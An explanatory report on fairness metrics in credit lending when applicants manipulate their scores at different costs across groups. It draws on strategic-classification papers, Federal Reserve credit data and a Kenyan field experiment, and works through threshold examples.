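# Fairness metrics under strategic manipulation: demographic parity and equal opportunity when groups face different costs of gaming a credit score

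## What do the fairness metrics measure, and what counts as gaming a score?

Many lenders decide on loan applications using a credit score, a number computed from a person's borrowing record to predict whether they will repay. Fairness metrics are statistics that compare a lender's decisions across groups of applicants, such as racial groups. The usual metrics don't account for the fact that applicants can change their scores in response to the lender's rule. Some applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and the same increase may cost members of one group less than members of another. Computer scientists call the study of how decisions compare across groups algorithmic fairness, and the study of how applicants respond to the rule strategic classification.

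### How a lender sets a threshold

American credit-scoring models use credit-reporting agencies' records of loans, late payments and debts in collection. The law bars the models from using race, ethnicity, national origin or sex. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that serious delinquency becomes steadily less common as scores rise in every major demographic group. This is why it makes sense for a lender to set a threshold, approving everyone who scores at or above it and refusing everyone below it.

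Where the number should lie depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Call an applicant qualified if he or she would repay the loan. A lender can wrongly approve an unqualified applicant and lose money, or wrongly refuse a qualified one and forgo a profit. If ρ(x) is the probability that an applicant with score x repays, the expected profit on a loan is

ρ(x) × gain − (1 − ρ(x)) × loss,

where the gain is what a repaid loan earns and the loss is what a default costs. The profit is positive only when ρ(x) exceeds loss / (gain + loss), so a lender with no other aim puts its threshold at the score where repayment is exactly that likely. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lenders for whom a default cost four times and ten times what a repaid loan earned. Those lenders break even at repayment probabilities of 80 and about 91 per cent.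 Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked backwards from a cutoff of 620, common for prime-rate loans, at which 82 per cent of people avoided default. For a lender content with that cutoff, a wrong approval costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as a wrong refusal.

### Three metrics and one table

Three metrics recur in this literature. For two groups, A and B, they require the following.

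- **Demographic parity:** equal approval rates. Pr(approved | A) = Pr(approved | B).
- **Equal opportunity:** equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of a group's qualified members that the lender approves. Pr(approved | qualified, A) = Pr(approved | qualified, B).
- **Equalised odds:** equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of a group's unqualified members that the lender approves. The additional condition is Pr(approved | unqualified, A) = Pr(approved | unqualified, B).

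Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in A and 40 in B are qualified. The lender decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified, refused | 20 | 10 |
| Unqualified, approved | 5 | 24 |
| Unqualified, refused | 15 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 65/100 = 65% | 54/100 = 54% |
| True positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 5/20 = 25% | 24/60 = 40% |

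The lender satisfies equal opportunity and fails the other two metrics. Group B's lower approval rate suggests that the lender treats it worse, but its higher false positive rate suggests that the lender is more lenient with it. Suppose the lender then lowers B's threshold and approves eleven more people, five of them qualified. Both groups now have an approval rate of 65 per cent, so demographic parity holds. But B's true positive rate has risen to 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, so equal opportunity fails because qualified members of A are now less likely to be approved than qualified members of B.

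The conflict comes from the repayment rates. If q is the qualified share of a group, then

approval rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate.

When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by (q_A − q_B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate). If the repayment rates q_A and q_B differ, the approval rates can be equal only if the lender approves qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes the score useless. The lender can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but with more wrong approvals. Starting from the table, it would have to approve 35 of B's unqualified applicants instead of 24.

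Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. It rules out even a perfect lender, because a lender that approved only and all qualified applicants would approve 80 people from A and 40 from B. It also lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. These objections are less persuasive to someone who sees the difference in repayment as itself the injustice, because equal opportunity takes repayment as given.

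The same authors found the pattern in the table in real credit scores. With one threshold for everyone, black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white ones, and demographic parity reversed this. A shared threshold kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. No single threshold per group achieved equalised odds, so they gave each group two, and applicants who scored between them got a loan with some probability.

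More recent data show the same pattern. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked the credit records of over 25 million people to census and tax data. Among people with no delinquency in the four years after they were scored, Black individuals had scores 71 points lower on average than White individuals. Yet among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black and 47 per cent of White individuals fell delinquent within four years. The first finding suggests that lenders using a shared threshold would refuse too many qualified Black applicants, while the second suggests that the score overstates how likely Black applicants as a group are to repay. Both are correct, which is possible because repayment rates differ between the groups.

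All three metrics use only an applicant's group, the decision and the eventual repayment. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such measures oblivious, and they constructed two cases that no oblivious test can tell apart because the statistics are identical. In one, the best score depends directly on group membership. In the other, it depends on something like wealth, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Oblivious tests also cannot measure what an approved applicant spent to reach the threshold.

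### Gaming and its cost

Gaming, or manipulation, means raising one's score without becoming more likely to repay. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrate it with school admissions. A school might consider the number of books in a child's household because it predicts the child's success, but parents who learn this can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper's definition covers only methods that break no rules. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, include fraud, such as applying under a stolen identity. Neither definition includes effort that improves an applicant's ability to repay.

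Qualified people also game their scores. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that creditworthy borrowers routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores.

The gaming cost is what an applicant gives up to raise the score, in money, time, effort or risk, relative to the value of being approved, which the models set to 1. If a loan is worth $2,000 to someone and raising the score by ten points would take $400 worth of expense and trouble, the gaming cost is 0.2. The cost can therefore differ between groups even when prices are the same. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that a gap can arise from what the manipulation costs, how heavily a given expense weighs on a poorer person, or how much each group values approval. The models combine all of these into a single number,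 which keeps the algebra simple but makes the number hard to measure.

### The game between lender and applicants

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues modelled gaming as a game in which the lender moves first.

1. The lender commits to a rule and publishes it.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and may pay to change his or her score.
3. The lender applies the rule to the scores it receives.

An applicant's payoff is 1 for approval or 0 for refusal, minus the gaming cost. The lender wants its decisions to be right about the applicants as they were before any gaming. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because the lender commits to a rule first and the applicants then react. In the idealised version, the lender knows the gaming costs and can predict the reaction. An anticipating lender takes that reaction into account when it sets its rule, while a naive lender sets the rule as if nobody would game.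 This is still the common formulation a decade later. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates it, and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) extends it to two groups facing a firm that announces its rule first.

A higher score helps an applicant only if it turns a rejection into an approval, so applicants game the score only when doing so has that effect and costs less than approval is worth. (The original paper sets the two outcomes at +1 and −1, which makes the limit on the cost 2; later authors rescaled it to 1.) Milli and colleagues proved that, if a better-looking profile always costs more to reach, any rule a lender could publish has the same effect as some threshold, because applicants choose the lowest-cost profile that passes. Studying only thresholds therefore loses little, at least when a single score sums up the applicant.

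Let t be the posted threshold, the score the lender announces as its minimum, and let c(x) be the cost of climbing from the bottom of the scale to score x. An applicant at x, below t, must pay c(t) − c(x). That is worth paying as long as it is less than 1, so the marginal applicant has the score e at which

c(t) − c(e) = 1, or e = c⁻¹(c(t) − 1).

This e is the effective threshold, the lowest ungamed score that still ends in approval. If even the climb from the bottom of the scale costs less than 1, e is simply the bottom. The distance t − e is the reach, the largest rise in score that is worth its cost. (Strictly, the applicant exactly at e is indifferent. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues assume that such a person stays put, whereas Milli and colleagues count the person as approved.)

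If every point costs the same amount k, the reach is 1/k. If a point costs 0.05 in the low-cost group and 0.10 in the high-cost group, the reaches are 20 and 10 points, so a posted threshold of 620 becomes an effective threshold of 600 for the low-cost group and 610 for the high-cost group. If an applicant from each group starts at 605, the one from the low-cost group pays 0.75 to reach 620 and gets a loan worth 1. The other would have to pay 1.5, so does nothing and is refused. If each further point costs more than the last, the reach also shrinks as the posted threshold rises.

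Everyone who games stops at exactly 620, because going higher costs more and gains nothing. A lender who sees a score of 620 cannot tell whether it started there or at 600. The fairness metrics are based on who ends up approved. After gaming, a group's approval rate is the share of its members whose ungamed scores reach its effective threshold. Its true and false positive rates are the same share among its qualified and unqualified members, respectively. Gaming changes only the threshold used in the metrics' formulas.

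The response rule requires applicants to know the threshold, their own costs and how far they can raise their scores. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to follow it exactly. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that a given cost produces a given rise in score. In their model, a person who games incurs a fixed cost, which varies from person to person, and draws a new score at random from the distribution of qualified people's scores. The person games if the improved chance of approval is worth more than the cost. Only unqualified applicants game, because a qualified applicant would be drawing from the same distribution again. Gaming has no fixed reach in this model, so its results do not translate directly into effective thresholds.

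### The credit scores behind the simulations

Most simulations in this field use the same data, which the Federal Reserve compiled for its 2007 report, ordered by Congress. The Federal Reserve obtained the records of 301,536 people from the credit-reporting agency TransUnion, as of June 2003 and updated in December 2004. It matched them to Social Security files, where people had stated their race when applying for a card. Before 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so staff estimated the finer categories for people who had applied only before then.

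The report ranks scores from 0 to 100, so that 50 is the median person. On TransUnion's own TransRisk score, the Federal Reserve's tables give these figures for the four largest groups with a recorded race:

| Group | People | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 148,568 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Black | 21,368 | 25.6 | 19.8 |
| Hispanic | 16,950 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Asian | 8,820 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

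Hardt, Price and Srebro put this material into the form that others reuse. For each of the four groups, they took the distribution of scores, on the original scale of 300 to 850, and the share of people at each score who did not default. Simulations therefore use a few curves and group sizes, not individual histories. Papers usually call the scores FICO scores, although FICO is a different company's product. They also tend to give the sample as 301,536 scores, but that is the number of credit records, and about a fifth of those people had no score.

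"Default" in these data means falling at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months, which is much more common than failing to repay one particular new loan. For a score of 620, Hardt, Price and Srebro give default rates of 18 per cent by the first measure and about 2 per cent by the second. They chose the first because it shows the differences between metrics more clearly. The "qualified" applicants in the simulations are therefore people who kept up with all their debts, a stricter standard than repaying the new loan.

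The data record accounts, late payments, scores and demographic details, but not whether anyone tried to game a score or what they spent doing so. In the update, the Federal Reserve found that over 18 months 17 per cent of people rose by ten or more points on the 100-point scale and 17 per cent fell by as much, but the data don't show whether a change came from gaming or from something else, such as a pay rise or an illness. Simulations treat the 2003 scores as ungamed, although some people had presumably already been working on theirs. Modellers therefore have to assume the costs. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), for example, applies to these data a cost proportional to the rise in score, with a quadratic version as a check.

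## Do groups face different costs of raising a credit score?

Models of gaming usually assume that one group can raise its scores at lower cost than another. The evidence for American credit scores is partial. Federal Reserve economists found a large racial gap in who benefits from one common method, but the gap had little effect on scores. Researchers in Kenya directly measured the cost of gaming, for phone use rather than credit records, and found that it varied widely between individuals but only slightly between the two groups they compared.

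### How borrowers raise their scores

The best-documented way to raise a credit score is to become an authorised user of someone else's credit card, who may use the account but is not liable for the debt. The account's full history then appears in the authorised user's credit record, including the years before he or she joined. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, trace this to a 1975 regulation meant to help married women, which requires lenders to report and consider accounts shared with a spouse. Lenders report all authorised users without marking which are spouses, so scoring companies cannot count only the spouses.

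In 2007, companies began selling authorized-user status to strangers. The customer paid $1,000 to $2,000 to be added to a well-run credit card account but received neither a card nor the account number, and the cardholder earned about $200 a month. This is gaming in the strict sense. A parent or partner with a good credit record can provide the same benefit for free.

Borrowers can also raise their scores by lowering their credit utilisation, the share of their card limits that they are using. Someone who owes $3,000 on cards with a combined limit of $4,000 has a utilisation of 75 per cent. A new card with a $6,000 limit brings that down to 30 per cent without any repayment. This can cost very little, but only people whom a card company will accept can do it, and they tend to have good scores already. Hu and colleagues use opening credit lines as an example of unequal access to gaming, but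 they give no data on who can open them.

Borrowers can also pay a credit-repair company to dispute unfavourable entries in their records. This is gaming if the entry is accurate, because deleting a real missed payment raises the borrower's score without reducing their risk. Deleting a mistake makes the score more accurate, so total spending on credit repair is a poor measure of spending on gaming.

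Scoring companies responded to the sale of authorised-user status. By 2010 Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, had revised its model to give authorised-user accounts less weight, and the rival VantageScore left them out. Becoming an authorised user can still help consumers build credit if the main cardholder has a good score, according to Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?*

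When Avery and colleagues rebuilt a scoring model without authorised-user accounts, it became slightly worse at separating people who later paid from people who did not. The decline was larger for people with at most two accounts of their own. Many authorised users evidently share finances with the cardholder, so the cardholder's record also helps predict whether they will pay. Having such an account gives a person an opportunity to game the score but doesn't show that they did so.

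### Who benefits from authorised-user accounts

Avery and colleagues used the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit records, which most of the simulations also use, and kept the 232,467 people with enough history to score. They used a scoring model built by Federal Reserve staff, with the same 100-point scale as the 2007 report. One point on this scale corresponds to roughly five FICO points.

They first recalculated each person's score without any authorised-user accounts, to see what the existing ones contributed. Then they added an imaginary account to everyone's record, opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They chose these features to estimate roughly the most a buyer could gain.

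| Group | Share with an authorised-user account | Utilisation of those accounts | Effect of existing accounts on holders' scores (points) | Effect of adding the imaginary account (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.5% | 10.5% | +0.47 | +5.5 |
| Black | 19.9% | 31.4% | −0.24 | +7.5 |
| Hispanic | 31.3% | 18.0% | +0.01 | +7.1 |
| Asian | 38.9% | 8.9% | +0.67 | +6.4 |

White people were twice as likely as Black people to have an authorised-user account, and the delinquency rate on their accounts was lower, at 1.0 per cent against 3.4 per cent. One would expect this if most people join the accounts of relatives, whose finances tend to resemble their own.

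The effect on scores was nevertheless tiny. The median change was zero in every group, and the average differences were so small that unequal access to these accounts explains almost none of the 28-point gap between the mean scores of white and Black people.

Adding an imaginary excellent account, to represent one that a borrower could buy access to, raised scores by 6.9 points on average, or about 35 FICO points, and by 22 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. It moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers, those in the lowest band of scores, into a higher band.

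Black people gained more from the account than white people did. If everyone paid $1,500 for it, the equivalent of one FICO point would cost a white buyer about $54 on average and a Black buyer about $40. So Black borrowers look like the high-cost group if people get these accounts from relatives, but like the low-cost group if everyone buys them at the same price.

A group's average gain can mislead, because gaming matters only for people close enough to a threshold to cross it. Black subprime borrowers gained more on average than white ones, but only 23 per cent of them moved up a band, compared with 28 per cent of white subprime borrowers. Among near-prime borrowers, the next band up, the shares were almost the same, at 31 and 32 per cent. These shares also depend on where people start within each band, so they too are an imperfect measure of each group's ability to raise its scores.

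The study has two gaps that matter for the models. It does not break the results down by income, and it can't identify who paid to join an account, because credit records do not show why someone became an authorised user.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders score applicants on how they use their phones, and 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a loan from such a lender at the time of the experiment. Applicants can game these scores. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

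For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi and built an app that imitated those of phone-based lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical phone-based loan.

The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls made in the evening. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers set the rates at random, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

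To turn these responses into costs, they assumed that changing a behaviour by x actions costs ½cx², where c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. Each further action then costs more than the last. A person who receives β per action keeps going until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens at

x = β / c.

The response to a known payment therefore gives an estimate of c. The estimate for sending texts was 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text produces about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls it was 0.48, so one cent per call produces about two extra calls a week. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones, since someone else has to make them. The average length of a call was almost impossible to change.

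Gaming was also easier for some people than for others. Participants who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it 9 per cent easier than the rest, meaning that the same payment changed their behaviour by 9 per cent more. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th. The researchers chose technical skill because it explained more of the variation than the other characteristics they tried, so most of the difference came from things they had not observed. The size of the twofold gap also depends partly on how far they shrank the estimates for individuals to reduce noise.

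These percentages overstate the differences in reach. If approval is worth 1 and costs follow the same formula, the largest worthwhile change is √(2/c). Someone who finds gaming twice as easy has half the c, so they can move about 41 per cent further. The 9 per cent advantage in technical skill extends reach by about 4 per cent. With a constant cost per point, as in many of the credit models, reach would double in the first case and grow by 9 per cent in the second.

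The difference by technical skill is also hard to detect. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the estimation with one randomly chosen week per person, which is closer to the position of a lender that sees each applicant once. The costs of the different behaviours hardly changed, but the effect of technical skill varied widely between random selections and, on average, had the opposite sign.

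Surveys are a poor substitute for experiments in measuring these costs. For seven behaviours used in the scoring rules, the highest cost measured in the experiment was about 100 times the lowest, while survey answers from experts and online workers implied a ratio of about 1.5. A scoring rule based on the survey costs was still predicted to perform almost as well as one based on the measured costs, so rough figures may be enough for a lender that wants to guard against gaming. Comparing two groups whose costs differ by a few per cent requires much better data.

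The Kenyan figures can't simply be applied to American credit scores, where the methods of raising a score are different and a single purchase can cost over $1,000. Researchers could use the same study design there, at least for behaviours they can reward and observe.

### What goes into a gaming cost

A person's gaming cost can be high for reasons other than price. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, list skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better decision and willingness to cheat. Hu and colleagues derive the models' single number as follows. Let v be the value a person puts on an outcome, and let u convert an expense into the burden it places on that person. An applicant will pay to raise a score from x to y if

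u(c(y) − c(x)) ≤ v(approved) − v(refused).

Applying the inverse of u to both sides gives

c(y) − c(x) ≤ k, where k = u⁻¹(v(approved) − v(refused)).

Here k is the most the person would spend to turn a refusal into an approval. Dividing every expense by k puts gaming costs on the scale used in the models, where the most the person would spend is 1.

Suppose three people can each reach the threshold by renting a card account for $1,000. The first would spend up to $2,000 to be approved, so her gaming cost is 0.5. The second needs the loan more urgently and would spend up to $4,000, so his cost is 0.25. The third values the loan as much as the first but is poorer, so each dollar matters more to her. She would spend at most $1,250, so her cost is 0.8. If the first person faced a fee of $1,600, her cost would also be 0.8, and the model would treat the two women identically.

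Low income doesn't determine which group has the higher gaming cost. Poorer applicants feel a given fee more, which raises their cost, but they may also have fewer alternatives to the loan, which makes approval worth more to them and lowers their cost relative to that value. Hu and colleagues assume the first effect is larger.

Social connections can affect how much a person pays to raise a score. Someone whose mother has an old, well-managed credit card can ask to join her account, while someone without such a relative may have to pay a company to join one. Access to information also matters, because a person has to learn that a method exists before using it. Basic advice is easy to find. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, counted over 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Telling good advice from bad still takes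 time and some financial knowledge.

The equivalence applies to the decision to game but not to remedies. Cash would help someone who can't afford the fee but would do little for someone who has never heard of authorised users.

### Where the simulations get their costs

Milli and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* all set their own values for the gaming costs and the gap between groups in their simulations on the Federal Reserve's credit scores. Hu and colleagues' results are theoretical and assume that every possible rise in score costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the other group.

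That ordering has to hold at every starting score, and the authorised-user figures suggest that real costs may not follow it. People under 30 had a mean score of 34, compared with 66 for people aged 62 or older, yet the imaginary account raised the younger group's scores by 10 points on average and the older group's by only 5. At the same fee, each point would cost the younger group half as much. Younger people may still be the high-cost group once their lower savings are considered, but their low scores do not establish this. A simulation that assigns the higher gaming cost to the lower-scoring group combines two separate disadvantages, and only the difference in scores comes from the data.

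## What errors does one shared threshold make when gaming costs differ?

A lender that can't treat groups differently has to post the same threshold for everyone. Hu and colleagues studied such a lender in a setting where it anticipates gaming and one group can game at lower cost than the other. They proved that the lender will almost always make mistakes, and that these mistakes favor the low-cost group. The lender approves some unqualified members of that group and refuses some qualified members of the high-cost group.

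### Why the errors run one way

Scores in the model run from 0 to 1. Call the low-cost group A and the high-cost group B. For any starting score x and any higher score y,

c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x),

so every possible rise costs a member of B at least as much as a member of A. Each group also has a qualification line. Members of A are qualified if their ungamed score is at least τ_A, and members of B if theirs is at least τ_B. Hu and colleagues assume that τ_B is no higher than τ_A, and that the lender knows both lines and both cost functions.

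Suppose first that the lender faces only group A. It wants the effective threshold to fall exactly on the qualification line. Someone who starts on the line will climb until the cost reaches 1, so the lender should post

t_A = c_A⁻¹(c_A(τ_A) + 1),

which is the qualification line plus the reach. Every qualified member of A can then get to t_A for a cost of at most 1, and no unqualified member can. The same reasoning gives t_B for group B. (The formula needs room at the top of the scale. If climbing from the line to a perfect score costs less than 1, no threshold keeps out all the unqualified.)

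The threshold that suits A is at least as high as the one that suits B, for the following reasons.

1. Climbing from τ_A to t_A costs a member of A exactly 1, by definition.
2. The same climb costs a member of B at least 1.
3. Since τ_B is no higher than τ_A, climbing from τ_B to t_A also costs a member of B at least 1.
4. Climbing from τ_B to t_B costs a member of B exactly 1, so t_B cannot be above t_A.

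A shared threshold below t_B puts both effective thresholds below their qualification lines, so the lender approves every qualified applicant and also some unqualified ones. Raising the threshold to t_B removes some of the wrong approvals without causing any wrong refusals. Above t_A, the lender approves no unqualified applicants but refuses some qualified ones, and lowering the threshold to t_A removes some of these refusals without causing any wrong approvals. A sensible lender therefore posts a threshold between t_B and t_A, however it weighs the two kinds of error.

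Within that range, A's effective threshold e_A is at or below τ_A, while B's effective threshold e_B is at or above τ_B. All the errors in A are wrong approvals and all the errors in B are wrong refusals. If p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of applicants, the lender's expected loss is

(cost of a wrong approval) × p_A × Pr(e_A ≤ x < τ_A | A) + (cost of a wrong refusal) × p_B × Pr(τ_B ≤ x < e_B | B).

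Raising the threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, even when the groups differ only in cost. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives another example in which two groups with identical qualifications are treated unequally only because their costs differ.

### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, scores in both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone at 0.5 or above is qualified. Raising a score costs 5 per unit in A and 10 in B, so A's reach is 0.2 and B's is 0.1. The suitable threshold is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B.

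| | Posted threshold 0.60 | Posted threshold 0.65 | Posted threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective threshold, A / B | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Approval rate, A / B | 60% / 50% | 55% / 45% | 50% / 40% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 80% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 20% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
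| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total error | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the middle column, the lender approves members of A who start at 0.45 or above, which is 55 per cent of the group. Those between 0.45 and 0.50 are unqualified and make up a tenth of A's unqualified half. In B, the lender refuses qualified people between 0.50 and 0.55, who make up a tenth of the qualified half. The total error is higher when the posted threshold is outside the range, and it doubles to 10 per cent at either 0.55 or 0.75.

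With 1,000 applicants in each group, a threshold of 0.60 means 100 wrong approvals in A, and a threshold of 0.70 means 100 wrong refusals in B. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either threshold. Demographic parity doesn't distinguish them either, because the approval gap is 0.10 at both thresholds. An auditor who checked approval rates would find a disparity, but couldn't tell whether it came from approving unqualified members of A or refusing qualified members of B.

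The choice of threshold does matter for the other two rates. A lender that wants equal opportunity should post 0.60, the most lenient threshold in the range, while one that wants equal false positive rates should post 0.70, the strictest. No threshold in the range achieves equalised odds, which requires both.

Which error matters more depends on whom it harms. At a threshold of 0.60, every qualified applicant gets a loan, but the lender bears the losses from A's unqualified borrowers, who may also be harmed if they default. At 0.70, the lender makes no bad loans, but a fifth of B's qualified members go without credit because gaming costs them more.

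### What breaks the tie

The three thresholds are equally accurate because the example is symmetrical. Unequal group sizes, among other things, would change that. If A made up 80 per cent of applicants, the total error would be 8 per cent at 0.60 and 2 per cent at 0.70. The most accurate threshold, 0.70, would put every error on the high-cost minority.

The relative cost of the two errors can also determine which threshold a lender chooses. Hardt, Price and Srebro's cutoff implies that a wrong approval costs a lender about 4.6 times as much as a wrong refusal. With equal-sized groups, the lender's losses at 0.60 would then be about 4.6 times its losses at 0.70. A lender that considered only profit would therefore choose 0.70, the threshold with the largest gap in true positive rates in the range.

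The shape of the cost function matters too. Hu and colleagues considered equal-sized groups with evenly spread scores, equally costly errors, and a cost in A that is a fixed fraction of the cost in B. They found:

- If costs are concave, meaning that each further point costs less than the last, the best threshold is the lenient one, t_B.
- If costs are convex, meaning that each further point costs more than the last, the best threshold is the strict one, t_A.
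- If costs are linear, every threshold between the two is equally good.

To see why, note that the total error depends on the distance between the two effective thresholds. When the lender raises the posted threshold slightly, a group's effective threshold rises by c′(t)/c′(e) times as much, where c′ is the cost of one further point. Under convex costs, points are cheaper at A's effective threshold than at B's, because A's is lower on the scale. A's effective threshold therefore rises faster and the distance shrinks, which favours a strict threshold. Under concave costs the distance grows. (The argument assumes that A's effective threshold has not hit the bottom of the scale.)

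The following figures apply this to the example, keeping the qualification line at 0.5 and making A's costs half of B's.

| Cost in B of climbing from 0 to x | Lenient threshold t_B | Total error | Strict threshold t_A | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14√x (concave) | 0.61 | 4.8% | 0.72 | 5.3% |
| 10x (linear) | 0.60 | 5.0% | 0.70 | 5.0% |
| 10x² (convex) | 0.59 | 5.6% | 0.67 | 4.6% |

The differences are small, so a moderate difference in group size or in the cost of errors would easily outweigh them. Which shape fits credit scores is also unknown. Björkegren and colleagues assumed convex costs for phone use in Kenya. Someone who buys authorised-user status pays one fee no matter how much their score rises, which fits none of the three shapes.

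Finally, a lender might care about how wrong each decision is. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, considers a subsidised credit-building programme that admits people according to how much it should help them. Applicants can become authorised users to look more suitable without benefiting any more from the programme. Admitting someone the programme would harm slightly is a smaller error than admitting someone it would harm badly. If each error counts in proportion to its distance from the break-even point, and both groups have equally many people near their effective thresholds, the best shared threshold is the break-even point plus the average reach, weighted by group size. In the example this is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, where the total loss is half what it is at 0.60 or 0.70.

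Bong also simulated a programme with three groups, making up 60, 25 and 15 per cent of applicants, with reaches of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The best shared threshold depended on the goal:

| Goal | Threshold | Total benefit | Loss in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 0.77 | 0.285 | 0.044 |
| Admit nobody the programme would harm | 0.90 | 0.283 | 0.073 |
| Smallest loss in the worst-affected group | 0.63 | 0.277 | 0.027 |

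As in the two-group example, the choice of threshold affected who bore the errors much more than it affected the overall result. The total benefit varied by less than 3 per cent, while the loss in the worst-affected group varied almost threefold. Using a separate threshold for each group removed nearly all the loss.

### Scores that combine several features

A credit score combines many features of a borrower's record, and some are easier to change than others. Hu and colleagues extended their result to this case, assuming linear costs. An applicant spends only on the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. If the lender gives feature i the weight g_i and changing it costs c_i per unit, the reach is the largest value of g_i/c_i.

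The main conclusion still holds. Each group has a rule that classifies all its members correctly, and any sensible shared rule refuses no qualified members of A and approves no unqualified members of B. The proof takes a rule that refuses some qualified members of A and expands it to include everyone whom A's perfect rule would approve. The expanded rule approves those qualified members without approving any more unqualified applicants, because A's perfect rule is at least as strict for members of B as B's own perfect rule.

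This depends on every feature costing B at least as much to change as it costs A. The evidence on authorised users suggests that this may be false, since which group appeared to have lower costs depended on how people obtained the accounts. If A can change one feature at lower cost and B another, the lender's weights on those features determine which group can raise its scores further. The lender could then reverse the direction of the errors by changing the weights.

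### What if the lender doesn't know the costs?

The lender needs the cost functions to work out t_A and t_B. Suppose that A's reach in the two-group example is 0.20, but the lender believes it is 0.25 and sets a threshold of 0.75 to keep out A's unqualified members. It then refuses qualified people in both groups, 5 per cent of all members of A and 15 per cent of B. The total error doubles to 10 per cent and no longer disadvantages only B.

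When a score uses several features, a small mistake about the costs can do much more damage. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, proved that for any difference between the assumed and true costs, there is some population in which a rule that would be perfect under the assumed costs is wrong half the time. This is a worst case, because they chose the population to maximize the harm. They suggest choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error across all the costs the lender considers plausible. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) extends this approach to decision-makers whose own choices affect the costs.

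A lender might instead estimate each group's reach by watching who succeeds. If people respond perfectly, each success gives a lower bound on the reach and each failure gives an upper bound. This worked very well in Bong's simulations with perfect responses. When responses were noisy, or applicants valued the programme differently, successes and failures occurred at overlapping distances, so no single reach fitted the data.

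Costs also vary within groups, as the Kenyan experiment found. Suppose that half of A has a reach of 0.15 and half 0.25, while half of B has a reach of 0.05 and half 0.15, which leaves the averages unchanged. At a posted threshold of 0.60, the lender now refuses some qualified members of B and approves some unqualified ones. B's true positive rate is 95 per cent, so the threshold no longer satisfies equal opportunity. The total error is 7.5 per cent at both 0.60 and 0.70 but 5 per cent at 0.65, so the middle threshold is now the most accurate of the three. One-way errors are therefore guaranteed only when all members of a group face the same costs, though errors can still lean the same way on average when costs vary.

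### Do people game this precisely?

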